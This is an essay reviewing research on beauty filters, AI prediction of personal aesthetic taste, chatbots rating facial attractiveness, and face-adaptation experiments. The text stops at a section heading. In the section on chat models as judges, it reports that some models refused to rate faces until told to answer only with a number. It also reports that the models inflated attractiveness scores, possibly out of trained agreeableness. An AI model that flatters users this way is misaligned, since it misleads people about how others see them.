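A single source can give different people different advice if it learns what each of them likes. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, tested how well AI can learn this. They had 30 people in their 20s, 25 of them men, rate 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. An AI interviewer then asked each person 35 questions in a text chat, including what art they follow and whether a picture has ever given them goosebumps.

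The system took an image model that had already learned average ratings from a large dataset and trained it to predict the individual's ratings. It then gave a language model the interview and the photographs with the largest prediction errors, and the language model proposed descriptions that might explain the errors, something like "quiet, lonely places". Another model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a final model combined these scores with the image model's predictions.

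Abe and colleagues held back 45 photographs for testing and measured the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. The gap was 0.549 points for the full system and 0.561 for the image model alone. The interview stage therefore reduced the error by only about 2% overall, though by 21% for the pictures people loved most. Most of the accuracy came from the other 255 ratings each person had supplied.

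Human predictors did worst on average. Each participant studied five other people's 255 ratings and interview summaries, then tried to predict their remaining ratings. The participants' errors were biased towards their own tastes. The table shows how often each predictor beat the best of the five humans who had studied the same person.

| Predictor | People for whom it beat the best human (of 30) |
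|---|---|
| Full system with interview | 22 |
| Image model alone | 22 |
| GPT-5, shown 12 rated examples | 16 |
| The person's own later ratings | 14 |
| Average of the other participants | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown 12 rated examples | 5 |

Few users will rate 255 photographs for a chatbot, so the rows with 12 examples are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, the results depended heavily on the model.

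When participants rated the 45 photographs again at least two weeks later, their new ratings were further from their original ratings than the AI's predictions were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's later ratings do.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can do as well as the person and still have a sizable error in its estimate of their stable taste. Suppose each rating is a stable taste plus some random mood with variance *v*. Two ratings by the same person differ with variance 2*v*, because mood affects both. If a model estimated the stable taste perfectly, its error in predicting a single rating would have variance *v*. Its estimate of the stable taste can therefore be off by as much as mood moves a rating before it does worse than the person. The second session may also have added to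 the fluctuation, since participants predicted other people's ratings of the same photographs, apparently before giving their own again.

The study is still the best support for the view that AI serves tastes people already have. It shows that AI can detect differences between people that a universal score would average away, and that human advisers tend to project their own taste. But friends' biases differ, while a popular model's bias would reach all its users. The study is also a small one of photographs, and its findings may not apply to advice about a person's own face.

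### Meitu's turn to individual looks

Meitu, the company behind China's leading beauty filter app, says it has moved from one standard of beauty to many. Its first photo editor, in 2008, could whiten skin with a single tap, and later versions slimmed faces and enlarged eyes. *Facial AI* quotes a 2021 interview in which the chief executive, Wu Xinhong, admitted that Meitu's products had "unified everyone's aesthetics" through internet celebrity face. Wu said tastes were now more open and the company was teaching users that "their own beauty is unique".

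Wu's admission is remarkable coming from a seller of filters, but it isn't a measurement. Wu may have been describing how people's photos looked, not what people liked, which would make it evidence of output homogenization. Meitu may also have been following a taste that already existed. The Chinese men in the study by Zhan and colleagues preferred the high nose and pointed chin of internet celebrity face. But that study appeared in 2021, when such faces had been all over the Chinese internet for years, so it can't show whether the preference or the faces came first.

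There's a commercial reason to believe in the change of direction, because TechNode reported in 2018 that companies like Meitu risked losing users unless they added new features as tastes changed. Hillenbrand and Cao call the talk of individuality a smokescreen. They asked DALL-E, Gemini and Midjourney for ten pictures each of young Chinese women, isolated the noses, brows, eyes and mouths, and found them eerily similar. But Meitu doesn't make any of those generators, and the prompts didn't describe any particular woman. A proper test would put several hundred different faces through Meitu's personalised edits and check whether the edits made them more alike.

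### Holding a taste in place

Even when a system predicts a person's taste accurately, catering to that taste may stop it from developing. Abe and colleagues warn that their own method could end up "fixing complex values that fluctuate over time".

A personalised system shows each of the five people, whose preferred lip fullness runs from 1 to 5, what they already like. A year later their preferences are still 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the group's tastes are as varied as before. But the second person, left alone, might have grown bored with thin lips and drifted to a 4. In that case, the system has changed that person's taste compared with the no-AI baseline by keeping it at 2, and their taste varies less over their life.

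The fluctuating ratings make this a practical worry. If tastes vary that much over a few weeks, ratings from one afternoon reflect mood as well as taste, and a system that treats them as settled will keep recommending things that suit that mood. Users may accept those recommendations as a match for their tastes. Participants gave average scores in the high 6s out of 7 when asked whether the interview had given them a clearer understanding of their own preferences. Perhaps they did understand themselves better, but people might give the same answer after accepting a neat description that was only half right.

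Abe and colleagues suggest showing users how uncertain the model is about them. A designer could also include some pictures that the model expects a user to dislike, so that the user's taste has room to change. The designer would then have to choose which unfamiliar pictures to show, and if every user got the same ones, they would all be steered toward the same pictures again.

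## Are filters and AI ratings narrower than human taste?

A filter is narrower than human taste if it moves different faces towards one look when people would have been happy with several. An AI adviser is narrower if its verdicts vary less than those of the people users might otherwise have asked. Researchers have tested filters mainly with face recognition software, and have tested advisers by comparing AI scores with human ratings of the same photographs.

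### Eight Instagram filters

Beauty filters are hard to study because most work only on a live camera and the companies don't share their code. In *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) got round this by running Instagram on a simulated phone and feeding it photographs through a virtual webcam. An automatic clicker applied a filter and saved the result, processing about 22,000 faces a day. They chose eight popular beauty filters, including "Just Baby" and "Caramel Macchiato", and applied each to an eighth of FairFace, a deliberately diverse set of 108,501 photographs.

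To test whether filtering made faces more alike, the researchers used six face recognition systems, which represent each face numerically as an embedding. For each system, they drew 500 pairs of faces and measured the distance between the two embeddings before and after filtering. The average distance fell for all six systems, even though the two faces in most pairs had different filters.

The test statistics give a rough idea of how consistent the effect was. Dividing each t-statistic by the square root of 500 gives the average fall in distance relative to how much the change varied from pair to pair. If the changes followed a bell curve, 65% to 75% of pairs moved closer together as measured by five of the systems, and the other 25% to 35% moved further apart. As measured by the sixth system, about 91% moved closer together.

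Riccio and colleagues also blurred the original photographs or reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels. In some comparisons, this made faces more alike by about as much as the beauty filters did. Blurring removes freckles, wrinkles and other details that distinguish people, as a skin-smoothing filter does, but it doesn't impose a standard of beauty. Some of the measured convergence, perhaps most, could therefore come from lost detail, with changes to noses and lips contributing little.

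A second experiment tested whether three of the systems could tell if two photographs of public figures showed the same person. They were right about 99.8% of the time with the original photographs. With the same filter on every photograph, the software could still tell people apart easily, with accuracy between 96.1% and 99.7% depending on the filter and the system. The lowest figures all came from a filter that also changes contrast and colour, and accuracy with the other seven stayed above 98%.

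These results are compatible, because a filter can move thousands of faces slightly in the same direction and leave each one recognisable. But recognition systems are an odd measure of whether people look alike, because they are trained to ignore lighting, makeup and anything else unrelated to identity, and those may be the changes that make a page of selfies look uniform. The pictures were also at most 512 pixels across, which hides much of the skin smoothing. The experiment could understate the convergence that people see as easily as overstate it.

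### Do filters make faces look whiter?

In *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, Riccio and Oliver (2022) used the same filtered photographs to test whether the filters move faces towards a white standard. They ran 5,000 faces from each of seven racial groups through two programs that predict a person's race. The table shows the average score out of 100 that each program gave the label "White".

| Group | DeepFace: original | DeepFace: filtered | FairFace: original | FairFace: filtered |
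|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 | 14.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Latino | 20.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 27.7 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 | 12.5 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 | 57.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |

The score rose for every group with both programs, which fits the idea of a white standard. But the groups didn't converge. White faces' scores rose too, and the gap between Black and white faces grew slightly, from 49 to 51 points with DeepFace and from 74 to 75 with FairFace.

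The rise among white faces also makes it less certain what the programs detect. They may respond partly to brightness or smoothness, if their training photographs of white people were brighter or smoother. Riccio and Oliver acknowledge that the programs themselves could be biased. Even without a filter, FairFace labelled many people as white, and it gave Indian faces an average "White" score of 42.

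### Bold Glamour

In early 2023 TikTok released Bold Glamour, a filter that redraws the whole face instead of overlaying an effect, so it stays in place when someone covers part of their face with a hand. The filter spread quickly. In *Does the 'Bold Glamour' filter push unrealistic beauty standards?*, Allyn (2023) quotes Annie Luong, 28, who tried it after seeing "a lot of girls turning on this filter".

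*Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in a plastic surgery journal that used software to measure ten women's faces with and without the filter. The filter made the upper lip 25% taller on average and the lower lip 16% taller, and it narrowed the tip and base of the nose. It also widened the jaw and raised the forehead, but most structural changes were under 10%. The skin changed most, losing wrinkles, dark patches and the lines around the mouth.

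The averages show which way the filter moves faces, but not whether faces become more alike. If everyone's upper lip grows by 25%, lips of 6 and 10 millimetres become 7.5 and 12.5, and the difference between them grows from 4 millimetres to 5. The difference shrinks only if thin lips gain more millimetres than full ones. To check this, a researcher would need each woman's measurements, preferably from many more than ten women.

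In *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does*, Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025) audited TikTok's Bold Glamour filter across demographic groups and concluded that it reinforces European standards of beauty. Their position paper, *Filters of Identity* (2025), reports that the filter lightens skin, enlarges eyes and lips, and shrinks noses. The filter also guesses whether the user is male or female and applies different changes to each, and users can't correct a wrong guess. Wrong guesses are more common for some racial groups, especially Black women.

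So Bold Glamour has at least two target looks, one for each gender it recognises. It could make people look more like others of their own gender while making men and women look less alike. A woman misclassified as a man gets the men's version.

Doh and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the filter's strength and choose among templates from different cultures. These remedies would affect narrowing differently. In the formula for a pull towards a target, *x* + *w*(*T* − *x*), a strength control lets each user choose *w*, but *T* stays the same for everybody. A choice of templates would let people have different targets, although most people could still choose a popular default.

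### More attractive and more unusual

In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested how a filter affects the way people judge faces. They started with photographs of 462 people of various ages and ethnicities and made a second version of each with a common filter from a selfie app with over 500 million downloads. Each of 2,748 raters, mostly white people in the UK and the US, judged ten faces on scales from 1 to 7. Five of the faces had the filter, but the researchers didn't tell the raters this, and no rater saw the same person twice.

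The median rise in attractiveness was one point. Scores rose for 96% of the faces and fell for none, which is good evidence that the filter matches a taste people already have. About 80% of the raters said they never used beauty filters when posting, so most weren't just approving a look they had chosen for themselves. But they had presumably seen plenty of filtered faces, and the study can't show what they would have liked if they hadn't.

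Raters also judged the filtered faces more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. This is an example of the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated good qualities. Someone might therefore use a filter so that others treat them better, even if they prefer their unfiltered face.

If everyone used these filters, looks might count for less. Attractiveness accounted for 33% of the variation in how intelligent people seemed in the original photographs, but only 4% in the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues think this is mainly because extra attractiveness stops helping beyond a certain level.

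The filter slightly narrowed the differences in attractiveness scores. Plainer faces gained more than attractive ones, and the variance of the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.60, a 15% fall in the standard deviation. But most of the effect was a general rise, with the average score going from 3.57 to 5.01. The narrower range of scores also doesn't imply that the faces looked more alike, since two people can both score 5 and look very different.

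Raters found faces more unusual after filtering, by an average of 0.53 points for women and 0.09 for men. A filter that made everyone look the same might be expected to make faces seem more ordinary. The result suggests that the filter doesn't simply move women's faces towards the average, but probably exaggerates certain features. The men in the study by Zhan and colleagues similarly preferred features well away from the average.

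The result is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because the researchers asked raters, "How unusual is this person? (Would they stand out in a crowd)". A woman with perfect skin, large eyes and full lips stands out in an ordinary crowd, but she might not if everyone in it had used the same filter. Raters saw one face at a time and never judged how similar two filtered people were. A better test would show them pairs of people, with and without the filter, and ask how alike the two look.

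Raters in the study also guessed each person's age. The filter made young adults look about 2 years younger, middle-aged people 11 years younger and older people 8 years younger, so the apparent age gap between young and middle-aged faces shrank by nearly 9 years. But the filter widened the gap between the sexes in rated femininity, raising women's scores by 0.98 points and men's by only 0.35.

Raters also guessed each person's ethnicity, and their error rate was about 4 percentage points lower for the filtered faces. If the filter had made everyone look white, they should have made more mistakes. This suggests that a higher "White" score from a computer program needn't mean that people see a white face. It doesn't refute the whitening result, because it concerns a different filter and a person with artificially lightened skin can still be recognisably Indian.

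### Chat models as judges

AI models also respond to filters. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven open multimodal models the same 462 people, with and without the filter, and had them choose between two descriptions of each person, such as "confident" and "insecure". On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers for 86% of the 91 choices. Where one description was positive and the other negative, the filtered face was nearly always more likely to get the positive one. The models were fairly small because the rules for using the photographs excluded commercial services such as ChatGPT.

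Grandas and colleagues tested four commercial models (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20) on 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). Each model rated one face at a time, with no memory of the other faces. Some models refused in early trials, until the researchers added an instruction to respond only with a number.

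All five authors work for QOVES, the beauty-advice company that ran the study, and four of them hold equity in it. Free chatbots could plausibly compete with QOVES, so the company may benefit from reporting that they flatter people. But the human ratings are public, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the company has no obvious interest in how well the models agree with one another.

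The models rated faces higher than people did. The human average was 3.0, compared with 4.4 for GPT, 4.5 for Claude, 4.7 for Gemini and 5.2 for Grok. Grandas and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models agreeable. Another possibility is that these well-lit portraits look good compared with the ordinary web pictures in the training data.

The models' scores also covered a narrower range than the human ratings, though the raw figures exaggerate the difference. Human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.57, and the pooled scores of the four models had one of 0.55, about two thirds lower. But the human figure includes all the disagreement between raters, which pooling removes. The study's measure of absolute agreement between people, 0.27, is roughly the share of the variance that comes from the faces themselves, so the average human scores for the faces should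 have a standard deviation of about 0.8 (the square root of 0.27 × 1.57²). The models' standard deviation is about a third lower than that.

The models' ratings differed less between demographic groups than people's did. People rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. All four models rated Black faces more favourably, relative to white faces, than people did. Only about 13 of the faces were Black, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

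This counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI applies a white standard. A subtler version could still be true, in which a model scores Black and white faces similarly overall but prefers narrow noses within each group. Grandas and colleagues examined age, gender and ethnicity but didn't measure individual features.

### How closely the models agree

The strongest evidence of narrowness is that the models agree on which faces are more attractive. A rank correlation of 1 means two judges put the faces in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

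| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | .35 |
| GPT, Claude or Gemini with one person | .43 to .46 |
| Grok with one person | .33 |
| One person with the average of everyone else | .59 |
| GPT, Claude or Gemini with the human average | .74 to .76 |
| Grok with the human average | .58 |
| One model with another model | .69 to .86 |

Two models therefore agree about twice as closely as two people. An earlier study by Kramer found that people agreed with each other more than with ChatGPT, but it used 63 raters, 40 white faces and single answers from the model. Grandas and colleagues averaged each model's scores over several runs (6 for GPT and Claude, 9 for Gemini and 41 for Grok), while each person rated each face only once.

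Averaging matters because it removes random variation, and judges agree more closely once that variation is gone. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If two single judges correlate at *r*, the averages of two panels with *n* judges each should correlate at

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .35 and *n* = 6, *R* is 2.1 / 2.75, or about .76, so two panels of six people would agree about as well as two of these models do. The formula also predicts that one person's ratings will correlate with the average of a very large panel at the square root of .35, which is .59. Grandas and colleagues found the same figure, so the formula seems to suit these data.

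The comparison with a panel isn't exact, because averaging six people's ratings removes differences in taste, whereas averaging six runs of one model removes only that model's random variation. The consistency of single answers matters more to an ordinary user, who asks once. In a pilot, separate runs of the same model agreed at .79 for GPT and Claude and .70 for Gemini. By the formula, two panels of seven people would also agree at .79. Grok's runs agreed at only .32, about as much as two different people would.

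Except for Grok, a single answer from one of these models resembles a panel's average more than a friend's opinion. People who send the same photographs to GPT will get much the same ranking, even if they live in different countries, whereas two friends who look at those photographs will often disagree about them.

But GPT, Claude and Gemini must also share something that the human average lacks. If each model correlated with the human average at about .75 and their remaining errors were unrelated, any two of them would correlate at about .75 × .75, or .56. Every pair correlated more strongly than that.

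All four models favored women's faces less than the human raters did, which probably explains part of why the models' rankings resemble one another and differ from the human one. The models may also have learned from many of the same web images and captions. A less worrying explanation is that they reflect the tastes of people outside the sample. The human raters were mostly young and mostly women, and the dataset doesn't record their ethnicity or culture.

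### If everyone asks the same panel

A panel's opinion is often more useful than a friend's. Someone choosing a photograph for a dating profile, for example, wants to know how strangers will react. The three better models scored .43 to .46 at predicting an individual stranger's ranking, while another person scored only .35, so people have a good reason to prefer the model.

The drawback is that tastes become less varied when everyone does this. If private taste accounts for 40 units of variance, moving everyone halfway towards the group's average leaves 10. Asking the same panel has nearly the same effect, because the panel's average has almost no peculiarities. If each person instead moves halfway towards a different friend's opinion, about 20 units remain, twice as many, because people lose some of their own peculiarities but pick up some of their friends'.

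Consulting an AI model would also shift tastes towards things the model rates highly and people don't. The arithmetic assumes, for convenience, that people move halfway towards the AI's opinion. These studies didn't test how far people actually move, or whether a rating changes anyone's taste at all.

Rating faces also differs from giving advice. A model that ranks faces much as a human panel does might still suggest different haircuts to different people, and one that scores faces generously might recommend a smaller nose to everyone. Researchers could show each chat model a few hundred varied faces, ask what each person should change, and count how often the suggestions repeat. Asking several hairdressers or friends of each person the same question would show whether human advice is more varied.

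## Does seeing altered faces change what people find attractive?

Seeing altered faces changes what people find attractive, at least briefly. After people look at faces with altered lips or proportions in a laboratory, they find faces with slight versions of the same changes more attractive or more normal, an effect psychologists call face adaptation. It's much less clear whether months of scrolling past filtered faces have a similar, lasting effect. Adaptation also makes tastes more alike only if people see similarly altered faces.

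### A mental average that moves

The usual explanation is that people remember an average of all the faces they have seen and judge each new face partly by its distance from that average. Carbon and Ditye (2011) review the evidence for this account in *Sustained Effects of Adaptation on the Perception of Familiar Faces*. If someone spends a while looking at faces with unusually wide-set eyes, the average moves a little in that direction. Wide-set eyes then look more normal, and the eyes in an ordinary face look slightly close together.

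Webster and MacLeod (2011), in *Visual adaptation and face perception*, compare adapting to faces with adapting to colour. After someone stares at a red light, a white light looks greenish and needs a little added red to look white. Similarly, after someone looks at squashed faces, an undistorted face looks stretched and a slightly squashed one looks most normal.

Because people tend to like average faces, changing which faces look average should also change which ones they find attractive. Rhodes, Jeffery and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Fitting the Mind to the World*. Participants looked at consistently distorted faces for about five minutes, with an eight-second reminder before each test face. The faces they found most normal and most attractive both shifted towards the distortion. This happened even when the viewed faces were tilted 45 degrees one way and the test faces 45 degrees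 the other, so tired cells in one part of the eye can't explain it.

Rhodes and colleagues probably went too far in suggesting that average faces appeal to people because they are typical, and that their particular features have no special appeal. Debruine, Jones and colleagues, in *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*, cite a finding that exaggerating the distinctive features of a very attractive face makes it less average but more attractive. So a shift in which faces look average can probably change some of what people like in a face, but not all of it.

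### When the next face just looks worse

Seeing a perfected face can also make the next ordinary face look worse without changing anyone's idea of the ideal, an effect called contrast. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (2018), people rated one face after another. For each point the previous face was above average in attractiveness, they rated the current face 0.23 points lower. The same pattern appeared with ringtones, but the effect disappeared when people alternated between rating faces and ringtones.

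The beauty filter that Gulati and colleagues tested raised the average rating of a face by 1.44 points. If the 0.23 figure applies to their scale, an unfiltered face seen right after a filtered one would be rated about a third of a point lower.

Contrast and adaptation are easy to confuse because both can make an ordinary face look worse. Suppose someone rates five versions of a face, numbered from thin lips (1) to full lips (5), before and after looking at faces with very full lips. The ratings below are invented.

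| Lip fullness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Rating after, with contrast only | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Rating after, with adaptation only | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The natural face, at 3, is rated one point lower under either contrast or adaptation. Under contrast, it's still the highest rated of the five, but under adaptation the person now prefers the face at 4, which is a preference shift. Researchers can't distinguish the two effects by testing only unaltered faces, so they need ratings of the whole range.

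### Fuller and thinner lips

In *Aesthetic Delusions*, Goldie, Cumming and colleagues (2021) collected face ratings from 48 women with an average age of 22.5. They used Photoshop to make 11 versions of each of 12 women's faces, from the thinnest lips the tool allowed to the fullest. Each participant rated every version of six faces for attractiveness and naturalness. She then looked at the other six women, either all with the fullest lips or all with the thinnest, and rated their skin, hair and youthfulness, but not their lips. Finally, she rated the first six faces again.

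Women who had looked at full lips gave their highest attractiveness ratings to fuller lips than before, and women who had looked at thin lips gave theirs to thinner ones. The two groups' favourite lip sizes ended up 0.69 standard deviations apart, a medium to large effect. The viewed and rated faces belonged to different women, so participants weren't just getting used to particular people.

Their naturalness ratings hardly moved. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a moving average, because a shift in the average should have made fuller lips look more natural, much as distorted faces came to look more normal to participants in the study by Rhodes and colleagues. Goldie and colleagues speculate that a short session can't change people's sense of what is natural because it rests on a much larger number of faces. Judging whether a face looks normal also differs a little from judging whether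 it looks natural, since someone can find very full lips familiar and still think they were injected.

Attractiveness ratings also rose overall after the viewing session. Participants rated extreme lips as unattractive, so the other faces may have looked better by comparison. Familiarity could also have raised the ratings, because participants were seeing the test faces for the second time.

Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025), in *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*, found a similar shift after much shorter viewing. They made seven versions of each of 24 faces, with lips from three steps thinner than natural to three steps fuller. Psychology students in Sydney looked at a face with lips two steps too full or too thin for 15 seconds, then rated a test face shown for about a third of a second. Half the students rated the same person they had just viewed, and half rated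 someone else. The table shows how far the most attractive lip size moved, in steps.

| Viewed lips | Shift when rating the same person | Shift when rating someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps too full | 0.42 fuller | 0.15 fuller |
| Two steps too thin | 0.38 thinner | 0.29 thinner |

The students' preferred lip size moved about a fifth of the way towards the size they had viewed when they judged the same person, and 7% to 15% of the way when they judged a different person. These figures assume that the students initially preferred lips close to their natural size, which was roughly true on average. Alais and colleagues also found that ratings of individual pictures changed by about 22% of the original range for the same face and 9% for a different one. Viewing lips with the rest of the face hidden had a weaker effect.

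"Fifteen seconds" slightly exaggerates how easily this happens, because students looked at the altered face for another four seconds before each rating after the first. The test face always appeared one second later, so the experiment shows that taste can change quickly but not whether the change lasts.

In both lip studies, seeing thin lips changed participants' ratings of other people's faces at least as much as seeing full lips did, and usually more. That doesn't fit the idea that people are especially easy to push towards preferring fuller lips. Perhaps these participants had already seen so many full lips that thin ones were further from their average. Goldie and colleagues find the effect of thin lips hopeful because it suggests that clinics could use pictures to reset the taste of patients who want too much filler.

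Both papers also warn of a runaway process, in which each increase in lip size makes the next one attractive. Goldie and colleagues compare it to the evolution of the peacock's tail. Adaptation alone can't cause this, because it moves people's preferences towards what they see, not past it. The pictures would also have to keep getting more extreme. This could happen if, for example, people had their lips filled to slightly beyond the size they currently like best and posted the result, and everyone else adapted to that. Neither experiment tested this. The mockery of "internet celebrity face" in China also suggests that people sometimes turn against a look once it becomes common.

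### Blurred and sharpened skin

Smoothing is one of the most common effects of beauty filters. *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* (Buerling, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adapt to it in four experiments, each with 48 people. The researchers blurred or sharpened the skin in photographs of 30 celebrities, leaving the eyes, mouth and hair unchanged. One group saw strongly blurred faces, another saw strongly sharpened ones and a third saw unaltered ones. Everyone then saw pairs of photographs, one unaltered and the other slightly blurred or sharpened, and had to pick the original.

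The table shows how often people mistook the slightly blurred version for the original.

| Time between viewing and test | After strongly blurred faces | After strongly sharpened faces |
|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 17% | 4% |
| 300 milliseconds, viewed faces upside down | 13% | 4% |
| 3 seconds | 14% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 28% | 13% |

Adaptation made people somewhat more likely to accept blurred skin as real, but even those who had just seen strongly blurred faces rejected the blurred version most of the time. All groups preferred the sharpened version to the original, probably because visible pores and freckles made it look more real.

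Buerling and colleagues report adaptation after delays of 300 milliseconds and five minutes, but not three seconds, and suggest that the effect may follow an unusual time course. A simpler explanation is that the three-second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052, where the usual limit is .05). The estimated effect was almost as large as after five minutes, and with 16 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only large effects. The five-minute experiment also differed from the three-second one in more than the delay, because it showed people all the altered faces in one long block before testing them.

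The effect was about as strong for celebrities participants hadn't seen during the viewing phase, and it also appeared when the viewed faces were upside down, which makes faces much harder to recognise. Buerling and colleagues conclude that people mostly adapted to blur in general, and that there is no substantial evidence that face memory robustly stores a filter's effects. The effect was still present after five minutes, which suggests some kind of memory, as they acknowledge, though perhaps only of how sharp pictures usually look.

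Participants in these experiments didn't rate attractiveness, so the results don't show whether they came to like smoother skin. Goldie and colleagues found that liking can change while judgements of naturalness stay the same, so asking people which picture is the original is a poor substitute for asking which looks better.

### How long adaptation lasts

Seeing faces with altered proportions can have a longer-lasting effect. Carbon and Ditye had students spend about 25 minutes looking at photographs of celebrities altered so that the eyes and mouth were too close together or too far apart. When the students later had to pick the real photograph from a pair, they tended to choose one distorted in the direction they had seen. The effect was still present a week later, and it extended to celebrities who weren't in the first set of photographs.

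The effects of shorter viewing seem to wear off sooner. Carbon and Ditye cite an experiment in which viewing distorted faces for 160 seconds had an effect that lasted 15 minutes, even though participants saw normal faces in between, but was gone after a day. They also describe research on a visual illusion with coloured stripes, which found two kinds of adaptation happening at once. One reaches its full strength in about 30 seconds and fades quickly. The other keeps growing with total viewing time and shows no sign of fading. If adaptation to faces works the same way, years of daily exposure could have a much larger effect than an afternoon in a laboratory, though findings about coloured stripes may not apply to faces.

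The distance between the eyes and the mouth helps people recognise someone, while how smooth skin looks in a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera. It would therefore make sense for people to remember a face's proportions better than its smoothness. If they do, a filter's larger eyes and narrower nose would have a more lasting effect than its smoothing, even though Bold Glamour changes skin more than any other feature.

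The week-long effect and the results on blur are about which picture looks real. The experiments that measured attractiveness tested people within the same session, so they can't show a lasting change in taste.

Pictures can also change taste by linking a look with status, even if the average look people see stays the same. *Visual Diet versus Associative Learning as Mechanisms of Change* (2012) reports that women who saw pictures of heavier or thinner women came to prefer bodies more like those, whether or not the pictures were glamorous. But glamorous pictures of heavier women also shifted preferences when the same set included unglamorous pictures of thin women, and adaptation to an average can't explain that shift. Retouched faces are both common and glamorous, so they might change taste in both ways. A fairly small number of admired faces could therefore have more influence than their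 share of a person's feed suggests.

### When adaptation makes tastes more alike

In the formula for a pull towards a target, *x* + *w*(*T* − *x*), *T* is now the kind of face a person keeps seeing, and *w* is how far they adapt to it. Suppose one person's favourite lip fullness is 2, another's is 4, and *w* is 15%, the larger of the two shifts that Alais and colleagues found between different people's faces.

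| What the two people keep seeing | New favourites | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both see lips at 5 | 2.45 and 4.15 | 1.7 |
| One sees 3, the other sees 5 | 2.15 and 4.15 | 2 |
| One sees 1, the other sees 5 | 1.85 and 4.15 | 2.3 |

Their tastes become more alike only in the first row. The second could happen if a filter adds the same amount to everybody's lips but the two people live in places where natural lip size differs. In the third, each person sees exaggerated versions of what they already liked. So it matters how similar filtered faces are, and the eight Instagram filters that Riccio and colleagues tested made faces only somewhat more alike.

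Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, looked for this kind of narrowing between countries. More than 400 people in Czechia, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Turkey, Colombia and Vietnam rated photographs of 195 Czechs, most of them students, who wore no makeup. The researchers divided each country's raters into heavier and lighter users of social media. If social media spreads a single standard, heavier users in different countries should agree with one another more than lighter users do.

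Groups of heavier social media users did not agree more about attractiveness than groups of lighter users. For women's attractiveness, the average correlation between groups of heavier users was 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.10 lower to 0.07 higher. Results for men's attractiveness also showed no effect of social media. Living in the same country raised the correlation by 0.13 for women's faces and 0.12 for men's.

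This is the most direct evidence on narrowing so far, and it counts against a large effect. But the comparison group was lighter users rather than non-users, and participants reported their own habits, which people often misjudge. People in different countries also agreed strongly to begin with, which left less room for agreement to increase. Comparing group averages can't show whether individuals within a country have become more alike in their preferences, and photographs of bare, unedited faces wouldn't reveal a new taste for lips or skin that hardly anyone has naturally.

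It's also possible that most of the change happens when people first see such images, and that extra hours of exposure add little. Fiala and colleagues cite studies of remote communities where people began to adopt "Western" norms of bodily attractiveness after mass media arrived. Everyone in their own sample had first seen such images long before the study.

### Filtering one's own face

In the experiment by Alais and colleagues, adaptation was strongest when people viewed and rated the same face. The faces were strangers', but if the pattern holds for a person's own face, filtering every selfie might change someone's idea of how they should look much more than their idea of how others should look.

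The experiments on self-filtering mostly measure how people feel about their bodies. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, describes one by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz with 187 adults. Some used an app to slim their own face, some watched a video of someone else doing so, and the rest used a filter that only changed colours. Those who slimmed their own face compared their real appearance with the filtered version more often, preferred the filtered version, felt worse about themselves and had a stronger desire to lose weight. Those who watched the video had some of the same reactions, but more weakly.

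People who feel worse after seeing a slimmed picture of themselves seem more likely to be comparing themselves with the picture than changing their taste. The study's closest measure of taste was attitudes to other people, and participants who used the filter expressed 11% stronger anti-fat attitudes. But anti-fat attitudes aren't the same as a preference for thin faces, and participants answered straight after using the app, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

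People don't always prefer the filtered version of themselves. Buerling and colleagues describe an experiment by Fribourg and colleagues in which participants looked at themselves through a phone while filters changed their eye size, face size or eyebrows. Participants often found the altered face less familiar and less attractive, and stronger changes made it unsettling. Those filters distorted single features and weren't all meant to flatter, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that people accept a change to their own face more readily when it fits a standard they already hold.

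Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Liking the Look, but Looking Less?*, found signs of such a standard in 45 female students in Tianjin. The students sorted faces and words faster when faces beautified by Meitu's app shared a key with positive words than with negative words. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how many beautified faces the students had seen before, so the result can't show whether exposure produced the preference. It is equally consistent with the app serving an existing taste.

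### Patients who want an "AI face"

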